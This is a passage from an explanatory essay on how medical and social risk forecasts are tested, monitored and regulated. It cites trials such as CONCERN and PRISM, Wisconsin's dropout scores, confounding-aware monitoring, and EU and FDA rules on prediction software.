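The other advantage of diagnosis is that the fact it tries to establish doesn't change, so Subelack and colleagues could reassess old mammograms. Pathologists can do the same with stored tissue. The evidence can still disappear, as when a patient with a cough recovers without an X-ray, but the doctor could have ordered one at the time.

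These advantages apply to scoliosis, pneumonia and most visible tumours. They are much weaker for depression, because another interview provides more of the same kind of evidence. They do not help determine whether a cancer is harmless, because that depends on what it would do if nobody treated it.

Korean doctors can now learn a little more about that question, because fewer patients have surgery. Kim and colleagues found that the share of thyroid cancer patients who had no thyroid operation rose from 7.9% in 2012 to 14.9% in 2018. Some were too ill for surgery, but doctors also monitor more low-risk tumours without operating. If most of those tumours stay small for many years, that will be direct evidence that such tumours are usually harmless, though only for the ones doctors considered safe enough to leave.

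## How to test and monitor forecasts that people act on

Researchers testing a forecast that people already act on need a group of people whose treatment the forecast did not affect, much as doctors are learning how small thyroid tumours behave by leaving some of them untreated. Such a group can help researchers check whether the forecasts are accurate and whether anyone is better off because doctors, teachers or judges see them, though some methods answer only one of these questions.

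### Randomised trials

The best way to find out whether a forecast helps is to show it to staff on randomly chosen wards and compare their patients with those on the other wards. Researchers usually randomise whole wards because staff who see forecasts for some of their patients may start to treat the others differently.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial in two American health systems. CONCERN forecasts whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. It relies on patterns in nurses' record-keeping, since nurses tend to write more about a patient who worries them. The care team sees a green, yellow or red icon in the patient's record. The trial ran for a year and compared 37 hospital units that showed the icon with 37 that did not.

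The researchers counted 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 stays without it (0.95%). After adjustment, the death rate was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch puts the benefit at one death prevented for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common with the icon, perhaps because doctors responded to the warnings.

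The way the researchers counted deaths may exaggerate the benefit. They counted a death only if the patient had not already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. If the icon led doctors to transfer more dying patients, some deaths would have dropped out of the count even if no lives were saved. The analysis also left out patients who declined resuscitation before any of these events, and a red icon could prompt that choice. Comparing all deaths among everyone admitted would avoid both problems.

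Trials of this kind have to be large, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. The number of independent patients that a trial is worth is roughly

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of patients, m is the average number per ward, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. The CONCERN trial had about 823 stays per unit. If ρ were 0.001, its 60,893 stays would be worth about 33,400 independent patients, and if ρ were 0.01, only about 6,600. Patients also move between wards. Rossetti and colleagues assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, although the patient's earlier care might have been on a unit in the other group.

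A trial can also show that a forecast is not worth having. PRISM is a Welsh score that, like Scotland's SPARRA, forecasts emergency admissions over the next year. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that gave PRISM to 32 general practices in random order and followed 230,099 patients. Emergency admissions, which PRISM was supposed to reduce, rose by about 1%. Health care costs rose by £76 per patient per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106).

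The trial does not show that PRISM's forecasts were wrong. Staff logged in only about eight times per practice, mostly to print lists for a scheme that paid practices to review high-risk patients. Practices did not have to do these reviews until they had PRISM, so the trial tested the software and the reviews together. The reviews may have uncovered problems that needed hospital care, or they may have done little good. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* cites an analysis of 36 studies in which closer management of vulnerable patients made no significant difference to costs, deaths or use of services. Knowing who is likely to be admitted will not help doctors if they have no effective way to prevent admissions.

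### Withholding some forecasts at random

A hospital that already uses a model can hide its forecasts for a few randomly chosen patients. Comparing their outcomes with everyone else's shows whether seeing the forecasts helps. The hidden forecasts also provide a fair test of accuracy, because nobody acted on them. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford that can randomise in this way whenever a model runs.

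The main drawback of testing a model on hidden scores is the time it takes. Suppose a hospital scores 20,000 patients a year and hides the scores of 5% of them, or 1,000 patients. If 5% of those patients have the event, the hospital observes 50 events a year, so it needs two years to reach the usual minimum of 100 for testing a model.

Doctors may also mistake a hidden alert for a low score, so the screen should say that no score is available. After seeing hundreds of forecasts, doctors may learn which patients the model flags and treat similar patients the same way, even when the score is hidden. The comparison would then underestimate the model's effect.

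Withholding a forecast is hard to justify if doctors believe it saves lives. Fybish and Susnjak mention difficulties with hold-out groups for both of their hospital examples, the forecasts of death and of readmission. Hold-out groups are easier to defend when nobody knows whether the model helps, which is usually the case when a hospital first installs it.

Doctors still treat the patient when the forecast is hidden, so the outcomes show the risk under usual care, not the risk without treatment.

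### Silent evaluation and before-and-after comparisons

In a silent evaluation, the hospital runs the model on current patients but hides every output. Corbin and colleagues did this with 12 models in early 2023. When a doctor ordered a blood test, a model estimated whether the result would be abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC on current patients than on old records. The sodium model's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71, while the calcium model's fell only from 0.80 to 0.79.

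The researchers suspect that some information in the archive was not yet available when doctors placed their orders, and that the live system recorded some things differently. Tests on old records can easily miss such faults. The five-week evaluation cost less than $300 in computing but also needed skilled staff.

Silent evaluation cannot show whether doctors will respond to the forecasts or whether their response will help. The accuracy it measures may also change once doctors start acting on them. A silent evaluation of a five-year forecast takes at least five years.

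Before-and-after comparisons are the weakest method, but they require only ordinary records. They can mislead if a hospital buys a model after an unusually bad year. If 2.5% of patients died that year and the usual rate is 2.0%, the death rate will probably fall the next year even if nobody looks at the forecasts.

A before-and-after evaluation is stronger when it includes comparison wards. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation of CHARTwatch, a Canadian system that warns of patient deterioration. The evaluation compared 13,649 admissions to general medicine, before and after the alerts began, with 8,470 admissions to specialist units that had no alerts. If, for example, deaths fell from 2.0% to 1.5% on wards with alerts and from 2.0% to 1.8% on wards without them, the estimated benefit would be 0.3 percentage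 points rather than 0.5. This assumes that, without the alerts, deaths would have fallen equally on both sets of wards, which is less likely if their patients have different illnesses.

### Wisconsin's dropout forecasts

Accurate forecasts do not necessarily improve outcomes. Since 2012, Wisconsin has used a Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system's forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-grade students. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.80.

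The system ranked students well, but the graduation probabilities it gave were too low. Roughly 80% of White students with a forecast of about 35% graduated, as did the same share of other students with a forecast of about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would put White students ahead of others who were equally likely to drop out.

Forecasts that are too pessimistic could be a sign of success, if schools helped the students at risk. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just either side of the system's cut-off, a method called a regression discontinuity design. The system labelled students with a score below about 75.5% high-risk and those just above it moderate-risk. A student with 75% and one with 76% are almost alike, but the state advised schools to help the first one sooner. The comparison therefore comes close to a randomised trial, provided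 that nothing else changes at the cut-off.

Among 1,888 students within one percentage point of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). That would be a large effect, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are consistent with no effect. Even the top of the interval is far smaller than the 45-point gap between forecast and outcome for some White students, so successful help probably does not explain why the forecasts were so far below the outcomes.

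The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off. It also compares two labels within the system, so it cannot show how students would have done without the system or whether the system helped those at the highest risk.

Randomised trials of similar systems were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite one in 73 schools, where after a year slightly fewer students were chronically absent but suspensions and low grades had not changed. Another, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. By contrast, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advising guided by student data raised graduation by seven percentage points. A likely reason is that the Georgia students received a specific form of help, whereas Wisconsin left schools to decide what to do.

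Perdomo and colleagues agree that schools may have lacked guidance and resources, but they doubt that individual forecasts were necessary. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. If extra help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate, choosing students by their school and district would do as much good as choosing them by individual score, and more accurate forecasts would add little.

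### Forecasting the risk without treatment

Trials of access to a model measure its effect, but a doctor considering surgery also needs to know what would happen to this patient without it. Prediction under intervention, the medical form of a conditional forecast, tries to estimate this from records of patients who did and did not have surgery. It depends on two main assumptions:

- There is no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who had surgery would have done as well without it, on average, as those who did not have it.
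- Each kind of patient includes some who had surgery and some who did not. Statisticians call this positivity.

Zugna and colleagues applied the method to the Turin men with prostate cancer, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. For each month of the five years after diagnosis, the researchers estimated a man's chance of developing metastases and of dying from something else, given his characteristics and whether he had had surgery. They then used these estimates to simulate 7,090 men with the same characteristics, none of whom had surgery.

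In the simulation, 7.4% of the men developed metastases, compared with 6.8% of the real men. A model that did not account for surgery ranked the simulated men almost as well as one refitted to them (AUROC 0.83 against 0.84). Leaving out treatment therefore seems to have made little difference to the ranking in this case.

But one of the results casts doubt on the first assumption. Men who had surgery died of other causes at 39% of the rate of those who did not. Removing a prostate is unlikely to prevent that many unrelated deaths. More probably, surgeons chose fitter men, and the records did not fully capture how fit they were. If so, the simulation, in which 14.9% of men died of other causes, exaggerates how many would have died that way without surgery. Nobody can check the simulation against real outcomes, because it describes what would have happened without surgery to men who had it.

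### Monitoring a model in use

The same assumptions matter when a hospital monitors a model that doctors already use. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat 800 of them, which halves their risk.

| Group | Patients | Heart attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Untreated | 200 | 40 | 20% |
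| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

The overall rate of 12% makes the model look badly wrong. The 20% rate among untreated patients suggests that it is right, but only if the doctors' choice of whom to treat was unrelated to the patients' remaining risk. Doctors might instead have treated the patients who looked worse. If the 800 treated patients would have had a 22.5% risk without treatment and the other 200 had a 10% risk, the average risk without treatment would still be 20%, as the model predicted. But only 20 of the 200 untreated patients would have heart attacks, so the model's forecast would look twice as high as it should be.

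The bias can also hide a forecast that is too low. If the 800 treated patients would have had a 30% risk without treatment and the 200 untreated patients had a 20% risk, the true average risk without treatment would be 28%. The untreated patients would still appear to confirm the forecast of 20%.

If doctors had chosen the 200 by lottery, each untreated patient could represent five patients, and their 40 heart attacks would give an estimate of 200 among the full 1,000. The fewer patients doctors leave untreated, the less reliable this estimate becomes. With ten untreated patients, each would represent 100, so one heart attack would change the estimate by ten percentage points. If doctors treat everyone, they cannot tell from the outcomes whether the forecast of untreated risk was right.

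According to Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, it is safe to monitor only untreated patients if the records capture everything relevant that influenced treatment. It can also work if doctors choose whom to treat using unrecorded signs, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose untreated patients with a 20% forecast have always had a 15% event rate, because doctors treat the sicker ones. If the rate rises to 25%, something has changed, even though nobody knows the true rate for all patients.

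The bias may change over time. Doctors who begin to distrust a model may rely more on their own judgment just as the model deteriorates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a case like this, the change in treatment partly hid the deterioration, and the chance of detecting it fell by 30%.

Too much trust in a model can also delay the alarm that it has become inaccurate. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a forecast above 50%, and the model then became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients. The alarm came much later than when doctors trusted the model less, because few high-risk patients went untreated. When the fault affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference. Feng and colleagues suggest warning doctors against over-reliance or, where it is ethical, withholding some forecasts at random.

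Retraining also delayed alarms, by a median of 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, more than half the simulated monitors never raised an alarm, often because retraining had corrected the model first, so a late alarm is not always a bad sign. Feng and colleagues also tested their method on records of a calculator that forecasts nausea after surgery. When the calculator's formula was left unchanged, the monitor raised an alarm during the covid-19 pandemic, whereas a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

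### Which monitor finds a fault fastest

Hospitals also have to decide what a monitor should measure. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several options for a model that makes two forecasts of each patient's readmission within 30 days, one assuming a follow-up appointment and one assuming none.

A monitor can keep a running total of errors. Suppose a hospital requires 80% of positive predictions to be correct. Each correct one subtracts 0.2 from the total and each wrong one adds 0.8. At 80% accuracy, the total stays level on average. If accuracy falls to 70%, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per prediction, and an alarm sounds once the total passes a limit. The monitor checks totals from every possible starting point, so a long run of good results cannot hide a recent fault.

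The researchers tested each of three criteria on data from ordinary care and on data from patients whose follow-up was partly randomised. They also tested a naive monitor that ignored treatment. In each of 12 simulated settings, a fault appeared after the first 500 of 4,000 patients.

| What the monitor checks | What it needs in ordinary care | Speed of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw predictive values, ignoring treatment | Outcomes only | Fastest when the fault affected everyone, but sometimes among the slowest |
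| Average predictive values, corrected for treatment | Both assumptions above, and an initial study of how doctors choose treatments | Usually slower than checking for overconfidence |
| Corrected predictive values in chosen subgroups | The same, and a target for each subgroup | Faster or slower than the average, depending on who was affected |
| Overconfident probabilities in any subgroup | No unmeasured confounding | Consistently the fastest of the corrected monitors |

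The naive monitor's best results are misleading. It was quick to raise an alarm partly because the measured positive predictive value had already fallen when doctors began acting on the forecasts, before any fault occurred.

Checking for overconfidence had the largest advantage when faults were small or affected few patients. It looks for probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100%, without having to give a few untreated patients enormous weight. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have deteriorated or may have been badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

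Randomising follow-up sped up the detection of some faults and slowed the detection of others. More patients had follow-up under randomisation than when doctors arranged it, so faults in forecasts for patients with follow-up were detected sooner, while faults in forecasts for patients without it took longer to detect. Randomisation made little difference to the overconfidence check.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital could reasonably check for overconfidence using data from ordinary care. But their simulations assumed that the records contained everything relevant to treatment. Where doctors act on signs they do not record, a randomized comparison is still safer.

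### What diagnostic tools also need

Diagnostic tools need most of the same tests as forecasts. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the treatment works, so showing a benefit requires comparing patients whose doctors had the tool with patients whose doctors did not, as in the MASAI trial. Silent evaluation is just as useful for diagnosis, and the 12 Stanford models were diagnostic, since each estimated what was already in a patient's blood. Before-and-after comparisons have the same weaknesses for diagnostic tools as for forecasts.

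Monitoring accuracy is easier for a diagnostic tool than for a forecast. Corbin and colleagues designed the Stanford models to discourage unnecessary blood tests. But if doctors cancel a test because a model predicts a normal result, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Feng and colleagues point out that this problem, known as verification bias, is closely related to the problem of treated patients, and that researchers correct for both in similar ways.

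The hospital can recover the missing answers by testing a random sample of these patients, without withholding treatment from anyone.

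## What regulators ask of forecasts and of diagnoses

Medical regulators generally ask no more of forecasts than of diagnoses, and they often ask less of long-range forecasts. They sort software mainly by how much harm a mistake could do and how soon someone will act on the output. By both criteria, a five-year risk score looks safer than a program that finds tumours. The European Union's ban on some kinds of crime prediction is unusual because it applies specifically to forecasts.

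### The international categories

The EU's rules for medical software draw on IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators. It has four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), which depend on the patient's condition and on what the output is for:

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
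|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Output used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Output used to drive care guides the next test or treatment, and IMDRF's examples of this use include software that helps predict the risk of a disease. Output that only informs care triggers no near-term action. Software that predicts disease can therefore reach category III at most, while software that diagnoses can reach category IV.

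IMDRF's examples follow this pattern. It puts a risk score for migraine in category I, one for stroke or heart disease in II, and one for colorectal cancer in a high-risk population in III. Software that identifies a skin lesion as malignant is in IV. But the categories leave room for judgment. IMDRF justifies the heart disease example by the criterion for critical conditions, then describes a condition that is not normally urgent.

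The framework is not a legal classification. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists prediction as a medical purpose separate from diagnosis and supplements the framework with questions for developers, including whether harm could occur long after someone uses the software. In the main worked example, a program searches health records for people with prediabetes, estimates each person's likelihood of developing diabetes, and shows doctors only those above a threshold. IMDRF considers the risk lower because the output is not urgent and doctors have time to review it. It also acknowledges that a patient below the threshold could be harmed much later because no doctor would look at her case.

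These questions cover late harm and wrong outputs, but not whether acting on an output could change the outcome it predicts. A developer could answer them all and still miss the kind of harm in the radiotherapy example.

### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, defines a device by its purpose. The listed purposes include prediction and prognosis, neither of which appeared in the directive that the regulation replaced.

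Rule 11 sets the risk class for software. Software that provides information for decisions "with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in class I, where manufacturers can usually certify their own products. An independent assessor has to approve products in class IIa and above.

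Under EU guidance, Rule 11 covers almost all software with a medical purpose, including software that determines someone's risk of developing a disease, according to a marked-up copy from Pharma Deutschland, a German industry association. The guidance was revised in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). It rejects the argument that a pure risk score belongs in class I because the rule mentions diagnosis and therapy but not prediction. An app that tells the public their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease counts as a medical device.

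This was a large increase in scrutiny. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24 Examples for Software Classification of Software as a Medical Device* notes that software used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment was typically in class I under the old directive.

A table in the guidance suggests that international categories II, III and IV correspond to EU classes IIa, IIb and III. A heart disease score would therefore be in class IIa. A program that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist would be in class IIb if it only aids the diagnosis, though the guidance puts software that detects melanoma in class III.

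A program that forecasts recovery from a coma should also be in the highest class, class III, if doctors use it to decide whether to withdraw life support, because a wrong forecast could cause a death. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the Regulation, including Rule 11.

### The FDA's new approach to risk scores

American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the FDA's interpretation of the law. In simplified form, software has to meet four conditions to be excluded:

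- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It uses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without giving a specific output or directive.
- The professional can review the basis for the recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that any risk score for a specific disease failed the condition about specific outputs. The FDA deleted this statement in January 2026, as two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. A score may still fail the condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. The FDA can withdraw this concession.

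The full guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, includes these contrasting examples:

| FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same forecast for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements |
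| A suggested diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results | A definitive diagnosis from images or other signals |

Alarms for sepsis also remain regulated, as does software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate.

The FDA reasons that people tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and that this automation bias is stronger when they have to act urgently. As a result, forecasts for the next day get more scrutiny than forecasts for the next five years, although errors in short-range forecasts come to light much sooner. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said at what point between 24 hours and the indefinite future its scrutiny ends.

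A doctor with plenty of time can review the inputs and logic of a five-year score, but she cannot tell whether a result of 10% should be 15%. The FDA recommends that developers describe the results of validation studies and the data behind the software, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their own patients. It suggests describing characteristics of the patients in the data, such as sex, ethnicity and medical conditions, but does not mention how doctors had treated them. In Nyberg and colleagues' simulations, a doctor who was wrong about past treatment could do worse with a forecast than without one.

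The concession might even cover a coma score that uses only test results entered by doctors, since doctors usually have days to consider the score, but the FDA does not discuss that case. A program that analysed the EEG itself would clearly be a device.

The FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that it is not a fundamental shift, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores can be dangerous if nobody has properly validated them. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without first asking for public comment.

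### Three tools compared

The following table applies the rules and published examples to one detection tool and two five-year risk scores. Regulators could reach different conclusions about a particular product.

| Tool | International category | EU class | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist | III | IIb, possibly III | Regulated device |
| Estimates five-year breast cancer risk from the same mammogram | II or III | IIa or IIb | Regulated device |
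| Estimates five-year heart disease risk from ordinary medical records | II | IIa | Probably no enforcement |

In the United States, the FDA treats the two forecasts differently because one of them, Clairity Breast, uses an image. Clairity Breast needed authorisation, which the FDA granted through a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA also classes programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms as moderate-risk, so a forecast and a diagnosis from the same image get similar scrutiny. By contrast, the FDA's examples of software it does not regulate include a program that suggests more frequent screening based on family history, past mammogram results and a genetic test.

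Neither the American nor the European approach accounts for how long a forecast's errors will stay hidden. Both treat a distant outcome mainly as a reason for less concern.

### What manufacturers have to monitor

Once a device is on sale in the United States, the manufacturer's main duty is to tell the FDA if it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. This system is poorly suited to forecasts, because a single heart attack in a woman with a low forecast risk is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. If a program misses a tumour, a radiologist can at least re-examine the mammogram.

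European manufacturers must also collect evidence on how their products perform in use. They must report on safety and benefit at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for classes IIb and III. The Regulation defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on health, shown by measurable outcomes that matter to patients. These can include outcomes "related to diagnosis", and better management of patients also counts. A manufacturer may therefore be able to rely largely on evidence of accuracy, without showing that patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks.

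In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real-world use, including which measures people use, where they get their data, how they detect a decline and what makes them respond. Its main concern was that performance can drift as patients, equipment and medical practice change. The request imposed no new duties. Any rule that follows will need to treat forecasts differently from diagnoses, because a forecast's measured accuracy can fall when doctors succeed in preventing the outcome.

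The FDA also lets manufacturers agree on a plan for future updates, so that they do not need a new review each time they retrain a model. The plan must specify how the manufacturer will test each update. If the only tests were AUROC and calibration, the recalibrated radiotherapy model would pass despite the deaths it caused.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to dealing with this problem. Its high-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an independent assessor. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale, its developer must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. But this duty does not clearly cover a model whose formula stays fixed while its forecasts change patients' care. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as policing and in August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission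 proposed postponing both.

Hospitals have published little about their own monitoring of prediction models. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, reviewed studies of models in use and found that few described ongoing checks. They also cite a study that compared 85,322 patients from before and after two Duke University hospitals introduced alerts based on an early warning score. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and there was no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Measuring the score's accuracy would not have revealed either finding.

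### Europe's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system to forecast a person's risk of committing a crime if the forecast is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data, and the Act's preamble mentions characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 a company that breaks it has faced a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

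The main exception concerns crimes that may already have happened. Police may use AI to help a person assess whether someone was involved in such a crime, as long as the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. This resembles the distinction between diagnosis and forecast, since police may use software to help establish what a suspect did but not to pick out a future offender from a profile.

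Much crime prediction remains legal because of the word "solely". If a police tool also uses other evidence about the person, the Act generally treats it as high-risk instead of banning it, and its developer must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The ban does not normally apply to forecasts of where crimes will occur, or to software that looks for suspicious transactions by companies. It is less clear how the Act would treat a score like the American Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age, current charge and court record.

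Lawmakers based the ban on the presumption of innocence, the principle that people should answer only for what they have done. That objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate forecast, so the ban does not show that lawmakers consider forecasts harder to check. Such forecasts would still be hard to check, both because of selective labels and because police who watch someone closely due to a high score are more likely to catch her offending.

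### Who should have to prove what

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue for a heavier burden of proof. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to forecast a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the forecast. Their examples include forecasts of who will drop out of school or mistreat a child. A program that diagnoses a disease falls outside the definition because it does not forecast the future.

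They raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it does not show what an intervention would achieve.
- Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict a substitute, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people in the training data often differ from the people the tool will assess.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning.
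- Technical adjustments cannot fix the causes of differences in accuracy between groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the money that the tool was supposed to save.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

Several of these objections also apply to diagnostic tools, which can be trained on unrepresentative data and work better for some groups than for others. The first objection is the most specific to forecasts, and Wisconsin's dropout scores illustrate it.

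Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that these failures are common enough to shift the burden of proof. They think developers should have to justify using such a tool in the first place, rather than critics having to show that each one is harmful.

People usually reply that someone will make the forecast anyway. A judge without a risk score still has to guess whether a defendant will return to court. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared expert judgment with formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better than the experts in at least a third of the studies and clearly worse in no more than about one in six.

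Human forecasts are also harder to audit. Because Wisconsin's system recorded a score for every student, Perdomo and colleagues could show that the scores were too pessimistic. Teachers' private impressions leave no record. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Rule 11 applies to a doctor who makes a prognosis without software.

Formulas do better than people on average, but that does not justify every tool. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, an American score that forecasts reoffending. It was right about 65% of the time, while the pooled judgments of people recruited online, with no particular expertise, were right 67% of the time. But those people learned the correct answer after each case. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that people did worse without such feedback, which judges rarely get.

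The reply also holds only if the decision requires a forecast about each person. To reduce missed hearings, a court can send everyone a reminder. In a New York experiment published in 2020, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text messages reduced missed court dates by about a fifth.

If a decision does require a forecast, the tool should be tested by comparing the decisions people make with it to those they make without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in their trial of the Public Safety Assessment. The tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations had suggested that an algorithm could do much better than judges, but the trial shows that developers cannot assume a tool will help just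 because algorithms have beaten human judgment elsewhere.
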